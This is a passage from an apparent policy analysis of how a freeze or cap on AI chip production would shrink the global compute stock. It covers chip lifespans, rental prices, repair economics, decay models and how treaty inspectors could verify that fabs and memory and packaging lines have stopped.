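Much of this dispute is about whether chips earn back their price. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026) distinguishes what a chip earns for its owner from what it would cost to buy the same computing capability today. That cost falls with every new generation, so a chip can be economically obsolete while it is still running. Even if Burry is right that the companies overstate their profits, their chips might still be in service in 2032. An agreement to reduce computing power depends on how long chips stay in service, regardless of profits.

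### How long a design stays in frontier training

Epoch AI has measured a narrower kind of useful life: how long companies use a chip design to train the largest models. It counted a model as "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. For each design, it measured the time from the chip's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. The data covered 149 frontier models and 14 chip designs, excluding consumer graphics cards.

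A design still in use has no end date yet, so the researchers left out any that had been used to train a frontier model in the previous seven months. They chose seven months because, for recent designs, 95% of the gaps between one frontier model and the next were shorter than that.

The five remaining designs, from Nvidia's V100 onwards, had a median lifespan of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, but they date from a time when companies spread frontier training over many kinds of chip. Each older design was used for about two frontier models on average, compared with nine for each newer one.

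The median comes from only five designs, so one more could shift it noticeably. The researchers could not identify the hardware behind some models. Companies also often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the lifespans slightly too long. Each lifespan is measured from the design's release, so a chip bought two years later has only 1.9 of the 3.9 years left.

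The end of a chip design's use in frontier training is also a poor sign that its owners will soon retire it. Epoch AI assumes that companies no longer train frontier models on the A100, yet CoreWeave's customer will be renting A100s until 2029. Companies mostly stop using a design for frontier training because faster ones arrive. After a production freeze, the last design produced would remain the best available, and companies could keep training their largest models on it until too few chips were left.

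### What changes without a better chip

Ornn, which sells data on GPU prices, suspects in *On GPU Depreciation* that new designs and changes in how companies train models reduce a GPU's value more than wear does. If so, a freeze would remove the main cause of retirement. If chips stay in service for five years, about 20% of them retire each year once the stock has stopped growing. Without obsolescence, that figure would fall towards the physical failure rate, which is probably between 2% and 10% a year.

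Under a freeze, a company might still buy used Blackwell chips from another company and remove its own H100s to make room, but that would only move the Blackwells between buildings. The H100s would then sell cheaply, probably to someone with a spare slot. The total stock would fall only if no remaining slot let an H100 earn enough to cover its running cost.

Nobody has stopped making AI chips, so the argument has not been tested directly. The closest thing to a test is the 2026 shortage, when demand for computing power exceeded supply. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes how chip factory capacity replaced electricity supply as the main limit on growth. TSMC was running its most advanced production lines at or above their planned capacity, and new plants take two to four years to build.

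SemiAnalysis found that rents on one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, although before the shortage most people in the market had expected them to fall as Blackwell chips arrived. Some customers renewed at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier. When SemiAnalysis asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left. Ornn's H100 price rose 22% in the month before 7 September, from $2.69 to $3.28. In mid-October, one index of actual transactions was at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). These series measure different things, so they can't be joined into one trend, but all of the prices are far above the cost of running the chip.

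Even older chips were in demand. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* tracked A100s that cloud companies offered for hire without a long contract. Between March and September 2026, the share in use rose from 74% to 90% and the price rose 20%, even though the number on offer grew by 13%. For one model that uses only a small part of its network at a time, Ornn calculated that a fully used A100 produced text for $0.12 per million tokens (pieces of words), compared with $0.27 for an H100. The A100 was slower, but its rent was low enough to make it cheaper per token. The speed measurements for the two chips came from different test setups, so the size of the cost gap is uncertain.

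Ornn also estimates that the five-year contract price for an A100 is 80% of the one-month price, compared with 60% for an H100 and 54% for a B200. A five-year A100 contract would end more than eleven years after Nvidia announced the A100's chip family. These are analysts' estimates, not binding offers, but they suggest that the A100 has already lost most of the value it can lose to obsolescence.

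The shortage also led at least one company to keep machines longer. CNAS quotes Meta as planning to extend the life of some older data centres because it couldn't buy new servers fast enough. The change applied to non-AI servers, some of which will stay in use for seven years instead of six.

In one respect, this evidence understates the effect of a freeze. Companies kept their old chips in 2026 even though factories were producing better ones in record numbers, and a freeze would end that production. But rents rose because demand was booming, and an agreement might reduce demand by banning large training runs and restricting what AI systems could do. Even so, the owner in the worked example wouldn't switch off any chips until H100 rents had fallen by nine tenths, so restrictions would have to go well beyond a ban on training to make owners retire chips.

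### Cars, repairs and spare parts

Economists have studied a similar choice in the car market. In 1982 Howard Gruenspecht argued that strict emissions standards for new cars could keep dirtier old ones on the road by raising the price of new cars and therefore the value of used ones. In 2015 Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem measured this Gruenspecht effect with American data on car registrations and prices. They estimated that when used cars gained 1% in value, the rate at which owners scrapped them fell by about 0.7%. In their model of fuel economy standards, owners kept old cars longer, which offset 13–16% of the expected fuel savings.

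Those estimates describe modest changes in price, so they don't apply directly to a ban on new chips. Owners also retire cars and chips for different reasons. They typically scrap a car when a repair would cost more than the car is worth, but they may discard a chip that still works. A freeze would remove the reason to replace working chips and, by making each chip more valuable, would make broken ones worth fixing.

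At September 2026 rents, a working H100 earns about $26,700 a year after running costs. A $3,000 repair would pay for itself in about six weeks. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded, the one repaired chip would earn back the cost of all ten in a little over a year. Today an owner can often send a faulty unit back under warranty or put the money towards a newer model, so difficult repairs are rarely worth attempting.

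Some chip owners in China already lack that option. US export controls bar Nvidia from selling its A100 and H100 there, so the owner of a smuggled chip can't return it to the manufacturer. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small Chinese firms were repairing such chips, one of them up to 500 a month. Independent technicians can evidently fix some faults without Nvidia's help. It is less clear what share of dead chips they could save, and their customers could still get some new hardware, because smuggling continued and Chinese companies make their own AI chips.

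A technician can replace a fan, a power regulator or a connector with ordinary equipment, but a fault inside the sealed package that holds the processor and its memory is much harder to repair. Owners can sometimes disable the faulty part of the memory and keep using the rest, and they can take usable components from units that are beyond repair.

Moving working GPUs between servers would save far more computing power than repairing dead ones. Many AI servers hold eight GPUs. If 4% of GPUs fail each year and the owner throws away a whole server when one of its GPUs dies, only about 20% of the servers would be left after five years. If the owner instead moves the surviving GPUs into complete servers, about 82% of the GPUs would stay in use, and the emptied servers would supply spare fans, power units and cables. This is harder with newer designs that fix two GPUs and a processor to one board,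 because the owner can't move them separately.

Large companies will do elaborate work to reuse parts when they are scarce. TechSpot (2026) reports that Meta moves memory modules from retired servers into new ones built for a different type of memory. Meta had to design its own chip to connect the old memory to the new servers, and it reportedly needs up to 25% fewer servers to run AI models as a result. These modules are ordinary server memory, though, which is far easier to remove than the memory stacks in an AI chip.

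### What could still take working chips out of service

Electricity would still be limited at the start of a freeze. Some delivered chips would not yet be installed, and an owner short of electricity might switch off old chips to run the new ones. Even retiring every chip sold before 2024 would barely reduce total computing power, because those chips supply only about 5% of the computing power sold by mid-2026. As other chips failed and stopped using electricity, the shortage would ease.

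Losing the manufacturer's support could matter more. In 2025, about eight years after the V100's release, Nvidia dropped the chip from version 13 of CUDA, the software that most AI programs use to run on its GPUs. Owners can stay with an earlier version, but new programs may not work with it, and security flaws may go unrepaired. A freeze would weaken Nvidia's usual reason for dropping old chips, since it would have no new ones to support. It would also take away most of the revenue that pays for support. Owners would probably pay for it themselves because they would depend on it. A large cloud company or a government could hire the engineers directly, but smaller owners would find support harder to get.

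Spare parts could run short even sooner, because owners could not order newly made GPUs as Oak Ridge did for Titan. Factories that supply other industries could keep making fans, power supplies and cables, but replacement processors would have to come from other AI chips, as would high-bandwidth memory if the agreement stopped its production too. Repaired machines may also be less reliable, as the operators of the BlueLM cluster found. Some owners would therefore retire chips that could in principle still run, which would keep attrition a little above the rate at which chips fail beyond repair, although probably well below 20% a year.

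Unlike a freeze, a replacement cap would let owners buy better chips, so obsolescence would continue much as it does now. If an owner could buy one new chip for every chip that leaves service for any reason, the owner in the worked example could remove 100 working H100s, fill the slot with 72 Blackwell GPUs and have 28 purchases to spare. A cap that counted H100-equivalents instead of chips would weaken the incentive to replace working chips but not end it, since the owner could still replace the 100 H100s with 43 chips as fast as Google's TPUv7 to save electricity or gain better memory.

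A cap that replaces only half of the losses would largely remove the temptation to retire working chips for new ones. An owner would have to give up two H100s, which together rented for $6.56 an hour in September 2026, to buy one B200 that rented for $6.75. The extra 19 cents an hour comes to less than $1,700 a year, far too little to pay for the new chip. That could change if B200 rents rose faster than H100 rents. By late November a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour on one measure, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), though H100 rents were rising too.

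Inspectors could also refuse a replacement unless the old chip had failed. But an owner who wanted a newer model might run an old chip hot until it failed, and inspectors would struggle to tell this from ordinary wear. It would be safer to allow only replacements that are no faster or more efficient than the chips they replace, so that an owner gains nothing from a failure.

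## How fast the stock would shrink

If AI chips fail at 4% a year and owners have nothing better to buy, a production freeze would leave about four fifths of the original computing power after five years. Other assumptions about how chips leave service give results from over 90% down to zero. A simple stock model shows where these differences come from:

next year's stock = this year's stock − losses + permitted production

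A freeze sets the last term to zero, so the result depends on how many chips drop out and when.

The curves below show the share of the original stock that remains, because the actual size of the stock is uncertain. Sales figures suggested a total of roughly 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports an Epoch AI count of more than 60 large data centres with about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the AI computing power in use, which implies a total of 44 million. The working stock can't be larger than everything ever sold, so at least one of these totals is wrong. The count of 12 million includes sites under construction, which may explain part of the gap. At a loss rate of 4% a year, the stock would shrink in the first year by 1.2 million H100-equivalents on the lower total and 1.7 million on the higher.

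### The same loss rate at every age

The simplest case gives every chip the same risk of dropping out, whether it is new or old. If the loss rate is d, the stock after t years is

S(t) = S(0) × e^(−dt)

and it halves every 0.693/d years. The rate applies continuously to whatever is left, so at 9% the first year removes slightly less than 9% of the starting stock (8.6%).

At a loss rate of 9% a year, which comes from counting every GPU and memory fault in the Llama 3 run as a dead chip, the stock would halve in 7.7 years, and 64% would be left after five. At 30%, the rate in *GATE*, it would halve in 2.3 years, and 22% would be left after five. At 4%, it would halve in 17 years, and 82% would be left after five.

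At a constant rate, the stock loses the most chips in the first year and fewer each year after, because fewer are left to lose. At 30%, it loses 26% of its original size in the first year and 8% in the fifth.

### A fixed life

Company accounts suggest instead that each chip works for a set number of years and then leaves service. In that case, how fast the stock shrinks depends on how old the chips are when production stops.

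Suppose that yearly additions of computing power had been growing at a continuous rate g until the freeze. (In this formula g is not the yearly multiple. For 2.5-fold growth a year, the rate You and Juniewicz estimate for new sales, g is the natural logarithm of 2.5, or about 0.92.) The amount added a years before the freeze is then proportional to e^(−ga). On the first day of the freeze, the stock consists of every chip younger than L, and adding these up gives

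(1 − e^(−gL)) / g

After t years, the only chips still working are those that were younger than L − t when the freeze began. The same sum over this shorter range gives

(1 − e^(−g(L−t))) / g

Dividing the second by the first gives the share that remains, for any t up to L:

S(t)/S(0) = (1 − e^(−g(L−t))) / (1 − e^(−gL))

With 2.5-fold annual growth and a five-year chip life, 98% of the computing power remains one year after production stops, 95% after two years, 85% after three, 61% after four and none after five.

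The stock shrinks slowly at first because the oldest chips retire first, and there are few of them. Only about 1.5% of the computing power is more than four years old when the freeze begins, so only that much is lost in the first year. In the last year, 61% is lost because all the chips made in the final year before the freeze retire.

The stock would not fall to half until about nine months before the last chips retire. Additions that grow 2.5-fold a year double about every nine months, so roughly half of the computing power is less than nine months old when the freeze begins. The stock would therefore halve 3.3 years after the freeze begins if chips last four years, 4.3 years after if they last five, and 5.2 years after if they last six. A longer chip life delays the whole drop without making it much more gradual.

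Actual sales figures imply an even later drop. In Epoch AI's quarterly data, 70% of the computing power sold by the end of September 2025 was less than a year old and 94% was less than two years old. If production had stopped then and every chip had lasted five years, 94% would have remained after three years and 70% after four, compared with 85% and 61% from the formula. The stock was younger because sales had been growing faster than 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled during 2025.

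The stock would shrink sooner if additions had grown more slowly before the freeze. If additions had been constant for years and chips lasted five years, a fifth of the original stock would wear out each year, leaving 40% after three years. Epoch AI estimates that the computing performance companies get per dollar spent on AI chips has risen by about 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, additions would have grown even with flat spending, and 64% of the stock would remain after three years.

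Old chips can lose most of their share of total computing power while most of them still work. Epoch AI's estimates for Nvidia show this with Volta, the generation that includes the V100. Volta chips supplied 95% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips in the third quarter of 2020 and only 2% at the end of 2024. Yet at the end of 2024 they still supplied about three quarters of their peak computing power, even after Epoch AI subtracted chips that it assumed had failed. Their share fell mainly because the total had grown more than thirtyfold. A freeze would end that growth, so the chips in use when it began would stay important until they stopped working.

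### Early failures and later wear-out

A more realistic model has a few chips failing early and more failing as they age. Epoch AI's Nvidia estimates use a bell curve of lifespans, with an average of five years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If the stock had been growing 2.5-fold a year before production stopped, this model would leave 96% of it after one year, 88% after two, 73% after three, 51% after four and 29% after five.

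The evidence for the five-year average is weak. Epoch AI took a midpoint between about three years, based on Titan, and about nine years, based on 268 GPU-related faults in the Llama 3 training run. The Titan estimate has the same flaw as the 30% in *GATE*, and the Llama 3 estimate counts every fault as a dead chip. Epoch AI acknowledges that the failures were not necessarily fatal and treats both estimates as lower bounds.

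Epoch AI estimated the total computing power of existing Nvidia chips using average chip lives of three and nine years. The longer life raised the total only from 3 × 10²¹ to 4 × 10²¹ operations a second. The assumed life would matter far more if chip production stopped. After five years, 4% of the stock would be left if chips lasted three years on average, and 94% if they lasted nine.

This case can also be built directly from measured failure rates. Suppose that 4% of chips fail each year up to a certain age and 20% a year after that, which is about the rate at Titan once its old GPUs had begun to fail in large numbers. If the rate rises when chips are six years old, 77% of the stock is left after five years and 30% after ten. If it rises at four years old, close to the age at which Titan's GPUs began to fail in large numbers, 60% is left after five years and 22% after ten.

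Because most of the chips are nearly the same age, they would reach the higher failure rate at nearly the same time. If the rate rises when chips are four years old, the stock would lose 4% of its original size in the first year of the freeze and 13% in the fifth. A forecast based only on losses in the first two or three years would badly underestimate the later decline.

### Which curve to expect

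Of these cases, a low failure rate followed by some wear-out fits the evidence best. Failure records suggest that about 2–10% of chips in regular use fail each year, and a freeze would remove the main reason to retire working chips. If the failure rate stayed constant within that range, 61–90% of the chips would remain after five years. At the middle rate of 4%, 82% would remain, or 77% if wear-out sets in at six years.

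The ten-year figures are much less certain. A constant loss of 4% a year would leave 67% of the stock, more than twice what would remain with wear-out at six years. No large group of today's chips is old enough to show which estimate is closer.

The fixed-life curves and the 30% rate describe a market in which owners keep buying better chips. So does a growth model by the economist Rice, in which AI computing capacity has a half-life of about seven quarters. That half-life measures how quickly capacity returns to its normal level after a disturbance, in an economy that can still buy new hardware, and the model's hardware is short-lived because it becomes obsolete. Reading the half-life as a decline of 40% a year would therefore not predict the effect of a freeze, under which owners could not replace their chips with new ones.

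### Replacement caps

A replacement cap puts some production back into the model. If owners may replace a share r of the computing power they lose, the loss rate falls from d to d(1 − r), and the stock after t years is

S(t) = S(0) × e^(−d(1−r)t)

If half of the losses were replaced, the stock would take twice as long to shrink to any given level. At a loss rate of 9% a year, it would halve in 15.4 years instead of 7.7, and 80% would be left after five years instead of 64%. At 30% a year, 47% would be left after five years instead of 22%.

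A cap that tightens steadily from full replacement to none over five years also leaves 80% at the end of the fifth year, because it replaces half of the losses on average. From then on, the stock shrinks as it would under a freeze, but two and a half years later. In general, a cap that tightens steadily delays the decline by half the time it takes to tighten fully.

The formula assumes that the cap counts computing power. If it counts chips instead, total computing power can grow even when the cap allows only one new chip for every two lost. In Epoch AI's sales figures, one Nvidia B200 equals about 2.5 H100s, so an owner who loses 100 H100s and buys 50 B200s gains about 26 H100-equivalents. To keep the total from growing, the cap would have to allow no more than 40 new chips for every 100 lost. This gain would disappear as B200s made up more of the failed chips, but it would return when faster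 designs arrived.

A fixed life would make permitted production vary widely from year to year. With a five-year life and half of the losses replaced, factories could make new chips equal to less than 1% of the original stock in the first year and 30% in the fifth. For a stock of 31 million H100-equivalents, permitted production would rise from about 240,000 to 9.4 million. Keeping factories small would require a separate limit on yearly production.

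The table shows the share of computing power left after each number of years. In all rows, the original stock includes every chip made before the freeze, and none are assumed to be hidden. Rows that depend on chip age assume 2.5-fold yearly growth before the freeze, and replacements restore half of the lost computing power.

| What the row assumes | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | 10 years | Years to halve |
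|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant loss of 4% a year | 96% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 82% | 67% | 17.3 |
| Constant loss of 9% a year | 91% | 84% | 76% | 70% | 64% | 41% | 7.7 |
| Constant loss of 30% a year | 74% | 55% | 41% | 30% | 22% | 5% | 2.3 |
| Every chip lasts 4 years | 96% | 86% | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3.3 |
| Every chip lasts 5 years | 98% | 95% | 85% | 61% | 0% | 0% | 4.3 |
| Every chip lasts 6 years | 99% | 98% | 94% | 84% | 60% | 0% | 5.2 |
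| Lives average 5 years, standard deviation 1.5 | 96% | 88% | 73% | 51% | 29% | 0% | 4.1 |
| 4% a year to age 6, then 20% | 96% | 92% | 88% | 83% | 77% | 30% | 7.5 |
| 4% a year to age 4, then 20% | 96% | 91% | 84% | 73% | 60% | 22% | 5.9 |
| Loss of 9% a year, half replaced | 96% | 91% | 87% | 84% | 80% | 64% | 15.4 |
| Every chip lasts 5 years, half replaced | 99% | 97% | 92% | 80% | 50% | 25% | 5.0 |

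### Chips already on the way

On the day a freeze began, some chips would be in warehouses, on trucks or in racks without power. The table includes them in the stock, but they would not be in use yet. The computing power in use would therefore rise before it fell.

Epoch AI's Nvidia estimates assume that chips are first used three months after they are sold. Epoch AI describes the basis for this assumption as loose, and also tested lags of one and six months. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year, installing the chips that had been sold but not yet used would raise the working stock by about 26% if the lag is three months, 8% if it is one month, and 58% if it is six.

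With a three-month lag, attrition would take about two and a half years to bring the working stock back to its level on the first day of the freeze at a loss rate of 9%, and nearly six years at 4%. An inspector who counted only running chips could therefore find more computing power two years into the freeze than on its first day, even if nobody had cheated.

Factories would also hold unfinished chips. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps before packaging, so a freeze would have to specify whether manufacturers could finish the wafers already in production. If a chip takes four months from the start of production to delivery, and factories finish everything they have begun, these chips and those caught in the three-month lag before use would together raise the working stock by about 71%. Attrition of 9% a year would take almost six years to cancel that increase. Scrapping the unfinished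 wafers would avoid more than half of it, at a high cost to the manufacturers.

### The cost of delay

By the same arithmetic, each year of delay in stopping production takes g/d years of attrition to undo, where g is the stock's growth rate while production continues and d is its rate of decline afterwards. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, that is about 3 years at a loss rate of 30%, 10 years at 9% and 23 years at 4%.

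Short delays matter too, because at 9% attrition a year, each extra month of production takes about ten months to reverse. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give its parties 120 days to gather their chips at declared sites. If a freeze allowed production to continue for that long, the stock would grow by 35%. Attrition would take more than three years to remove that increase at 9% a year, or seven and a half years at 4%.

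*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Somala and You, 2026) puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents. A stock of 31 million H100-equivalents losing 4% a year would take about 20 months to lose as much as this single supplier shipped in that quarter.

Delaying the halt in production sets the shrinkage back less if chips have a fixed lifespan, but the setback is still large. If every chip lasted five years, a stock that had grown for one more year would take about four and a half years to shrink back to the size at which it would have stopped growing without the delay. The last chip would retire exactly one year later.

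These estimates assume that the stock keeps growing rapidly, but factory capacity may slow that growth. If the stock were growing 1.5-fold a year, undoing a year's delay in stopping production would take 4.5 years instead of 10 at an annual loss rate of 9%, and about 10 years instead of 23 at a rate of 4%.

The equations imply that five years of losses at 9% a year would reduce computing power to its level about six months before the freeze. At 4% a year, it would fall to its level less than three months before the freeze.

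Most of a freeze's effect would therefore come from preventing new chips. Suppose the stock would otherwise grow 1.5-fold a year, well below the recent pace. After five years it would be 7.6 times its original size, while a freeze with losses of 9% a year would leave it at 0.64 times. About 95% of that difference would come from chips that were never made, and the rest from chips that wore out.

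## Checking that factories have stopped

A freeze would have to cover only a few factories, but each party would need to be sure that the others had stopped theirs. These factories also make processors for phones and computers, and most governments would want that production to continue.

### From lithography machine to server

A chipmaker starts with a set of masks, the plates that carry the circuit patterns. A lithography machine projects each pattern onto a silicon wafer, and other machines etch the wafer and add the next layer of material. Meanwhile, memory companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking memory chips and connecting them with vertical wires. A packaging plant then combines the HBM with the processor. After the finished chip is tested, another company builds it into a server.

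| Step (outside China) | Who controls it | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML builds every extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine | Serial numbers, locations, service visits, spare parts |
| Masks | Mostly the chipmakers themselves | New mask orders, and whether old AI masks are still under seal |
| Processor wafers | TSMC, with around 90% of the most advanced production | Wafers started, finished and scrapped |
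| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Output of the stacking lines |
| Packaging | Mostly TSMC | Number and type of packages |
| Testing and servers | Several contractors, many of them Taiwanese | Test records and shipments |

Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that fewer than 20 plants make cutting-edge AI chips. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that TSMC's advanced packaging, called CoWoS, has no rival of similar scale or yield.

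Much of the checking would consist of comparing records. The number of blank wafers a fab buys should equal the number finished, scrapped or still on the line, and the number of processors it ships should equal the number the packaging plant receives. Even small errors would matter. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 60 processors the size of the one in an H100. If a fab starts 50,000 wafers a month, falsely records 1% of them as scrap, and gets 30 working processors from each of those, it gains 15,000 undeclared processors a month, or 180,000 a year.

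It would then need 900,000 stacks of HBM memory, five for each of the 180,000 H100s, and a memory company would have to supply these and leave them out of its records. TSMC is Taiwanese, two of the HBM makers are South Korean and the third is American. Companies under different governments would therefore have to falsify their records together, which makes large-scale cheating in this supply chain hard to hide.

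### What shows from outside, and what needs people on site

Other countries could gather some of the evidence without permission. Scher and Thiergart think a satellite search for new fabs could be running within a year. Electricity use would also help, because a fab runs its air filters, pumps and cooling day and night. If consumption collapses, the plant has almost certainly stopped. Normal consumption shows that the plant is running but not which chips it is making, since phone and AI processors are made on much the same machines. EUV machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so ASML's service records would show which machines were still in use, but not what they were making.

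Inspectors have to visit a plant to find out what it makes. Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have them monitor the production of high-bandwidth memory and processor wafers, then testing, packaging and assembly. It leaves the methods to an annex that has not yet been written.

The main precedent is the 1987 INF Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. For thirteen years, each side could post inspectors at the gates of a factory that had made such missiles. The inspectors could weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry one and X-ray some of those vehicles, but they could not go inside the factory. The plant at Votkinsk in Russia still assembled a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20, so American inspectors used an X-ray scanner to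 tell them apart.

Chips are easy to carry past a gate, since one person can lift a standard pod of 25 wafers, which has room for about 1,500 H100-sized processors. Gate inspectors would have to search every parcel. They would also have to identify each wafer, because the plant would still be shipping phone processors. Tracking the wafers inside the plant would be more reliable.

That would take few inspectors by the standards of arms control. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which maintains a database of arms control agreements, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The same effort across 20 fabs would allow almost three visits to each fab per week. Memory and packaging plants would add to the work. Inspectors could also work permanently at the most important sites, as they do in the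 United States, which keeps two resident inspectors at each of its commercial nuclear power plants.

Many governments don't recognise Taiwan, so it might be unable to sign the treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Taiwan is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an agreement with the agency and the United States. A similar arrangement could cover TSMC. But the company's manufacturing methods are among the most valuable trade secrets in the world, and it would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors watch its production lines.

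In two papers, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have rated how ready these methods are. The later paper is *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025).

| Method | Scher and Thiergart | Barnett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting new or unregistered fabs | High, under 1 year | High |
| Inspecting working fabs | High, under 1 year | Medium |
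| Tracking or restricting equipment and materials | Medium, 1–3 years | Medium |
| Confirming that a fab has shut down | Not rated separately | High |

The two ratings for inspecting fabs conflict less than they seem to. Scher and Thiergart rate a method "high" when no major technical obstacle remains, and they assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Barnett and colleagues rate a method "medium" when implementing it would take significant effort. Fab inspection could easily meet both criteria. All of these ratings are quick judgements, and Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of theirs.

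Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, rely more on people who would know about a violation. They mainly discuss how to verify what owners do with their chips, and treat satellite images as a supplement because a determined state could evade detection by them. They think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner than most technical methods, but that the reliability of these programmes and interviews would depend on how many people knew of the violation and how loyal those people were.

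Fabs may suit this approach. One interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that in normal commercial practice, many employees would learn of a change to an existing chip's masks, because the company's software requires approvals, several people have to sign off, and engineers test the new chips for anomalies. But a government that wanted to cheat could bypass some of the approvals and choose a small team that it trusted and watched.

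### Telling AI chips from other chips

If a freeze covered only AI chips, TSMC could keep making phone processors on the same lines, and inspectors would have to recognise which chips were AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect this to be easy with current designs, because AI chips have large amounts of HBM and many circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. AI chips are also larger. An H100's processor covers 814 square millimetres, close to the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, while a phone processor covers about 100. An inspector could tell the wafers apart by eye, because an H100 wafer has about 60 large rectangles and a phone processor wafer has about 600 small ones.

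These markers describe what companies currently choose to build, and a company could design around each of them. Some AI chips already do without HBM. Chips from the American company Groq keep their data in memory on the processor itself, and in 2025 Nvidia announced an AI chip, Rubin CPX, that uses the type of memory found in gaming cards. Nearly every new phone and laptop processor can multiply matrices, so inspectors would have to measure how fast a chip does it. A designer can also divide a large processor into smaller pieces and join them during packaging, as AMD does in its MI300 chips.

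Such changes would reduce performance, and a new design usually takes a year or more. The markers would therefore work well at the start of a freeze and less well later. The draft treaty's limits on chip research would slow this redesign work, but a company could call its new design a graphics or networking processor.

The draft treaty also does not define an AI chip precisely. It regulates groups of connected chips by their total computing power, on the view that there is no sharp boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips. This works in a data centre, but chips in a fab are not yet connected to anything, so a freeze would need a limit for each chip.

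A production limit could be modelled on US export controls, which depend on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the seller markets it for data centres. Nvidia responded to those controls with slower chips such as the H20. A production limit would encourage chipmakers to do the same, so it would have to be well below the performance of a useful AI chip, and low enough to stop buyers from making up the difference with more of the slower chips.

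A low limit would soon affect gaming. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card released in 2025, has about two fifths of an H100's speed in 8-bit operations. TSMC makes its processor with the same family of processes as the H100's, and the card needs neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Checking masks might not show which market a chip is for, because Nvidia sometimes uses the same processor design in gaming and data centre cards, as it did for the RTX 4090 and the L40S.

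Gaming cards are poor substitutes for AI chips in training the largest models. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB in an H100, and lacks the fast links that let AI chips work together. But it can still run many trained models. If chipmakers switched every wafer now used for AI chips to processors like this one, they would still produce roughly 40% as much computing power as they do today, at least on paper. That is over 7 million H100-equivalents a year, about six times what attrition would remove from the world's stock at a loss rate of 4%.

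A sudden jump in the production of gaming cards would be suspicious, because gamers would not buy that many. A freeze could also cap the number of powerful gaming cards or ban the fastest ones. Enforcing such rules after the cards were sold would be much harder. Barnett and colleagues give the monitoring of consumer computers their lowest readiness rating, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave gaming cards out of their analysis.

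Inspectors could detect a disguised design by taking finished chips at random, removing their layers one by one, and comparing the circuits with the approved plans. Baker and colleagues suggest this as a way to find hidden flaws in security hardware, but call it technically ambitious. Chip designers would also have to reveal their plans. Scher and Thiergart suggest leaving this work to a small group of experts from each country, under strict security. For a production freeze, the experts might only need to estimate how quickly the chip could multiply matrices and exchange data with other chips, without understanding every circuit.

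### Closing more than the AI lines

Inspectors could avoid these judgements if advanced fabs closed completely. Barnett and colleagues briefly outline a worldwide "Chip Production Moratorium", which would pause the production of new AI computing hardware. They expect that rival states could verify it independently "with ease", because inspectors would only have to check that nobody was making new cutting-edge chips. This is convincing if the fabs shut down, since satellites and electricity data could confirm the closure, but much less so if they stay open to make phone processors.

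A full shutdown would be enormously expensive. TSMC alone had sales of more than $100 billion in 2025, and the world would lose its supply of new high-end phones, laptops and servers along with AI chips. Governments that might accept a halt to AI chip production would probably reject a full shutdown.

They could instead close every HBM stacking line and every advanced packaging line, and leave the fabs open. Inspectors would then check that the lines are closed, which is easier than recognising a forbidden product. Memory companies could keep making ordinary memory, because stacking is the main difference between it and HBM. Some supercomputer and networking processors would become unavailable, but phones and most computers would not. Designers could still produce AI chips without HBM, so the closures would have to be combined with a limit on each chip's performance. This seems better than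 closing the fabs or relying on product inspection alone.

Under a replacement cap, HBM production and packaging could not stop completely, because some AI chips would still need them. Inspectors would have to count the permitted chips and track them to their data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the locations and owners of a random sample of chips from manufacture to destruction. This is harder than enforcing a total ban, under which a single newly made chip would prove a violation.

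### China's separate supply chain

Cross-checking records between countries works poorly in China because it is building its own version of every step of chip production. Huawei designs the best-known Chinese AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, fabricates them. Export controls keep SMIC from buying EUV machines, so it uses older lithography machines that need more steps to produce comparable circuits. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei is also building a network of fabs with state support, to make and package processors and memory in China. A government hiding production could order all of these companies to falsify their records.

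Outsiders don't agree on how much China produces. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects Huawei's output in 2026 to equal 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, according to a Hudson Institute article. It puts US production at about 6.89 million, so Huawei would make 1–2% as much. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, as the similar B200 does, Huawei's output would equal about 155,000 to 400,000 H100s.

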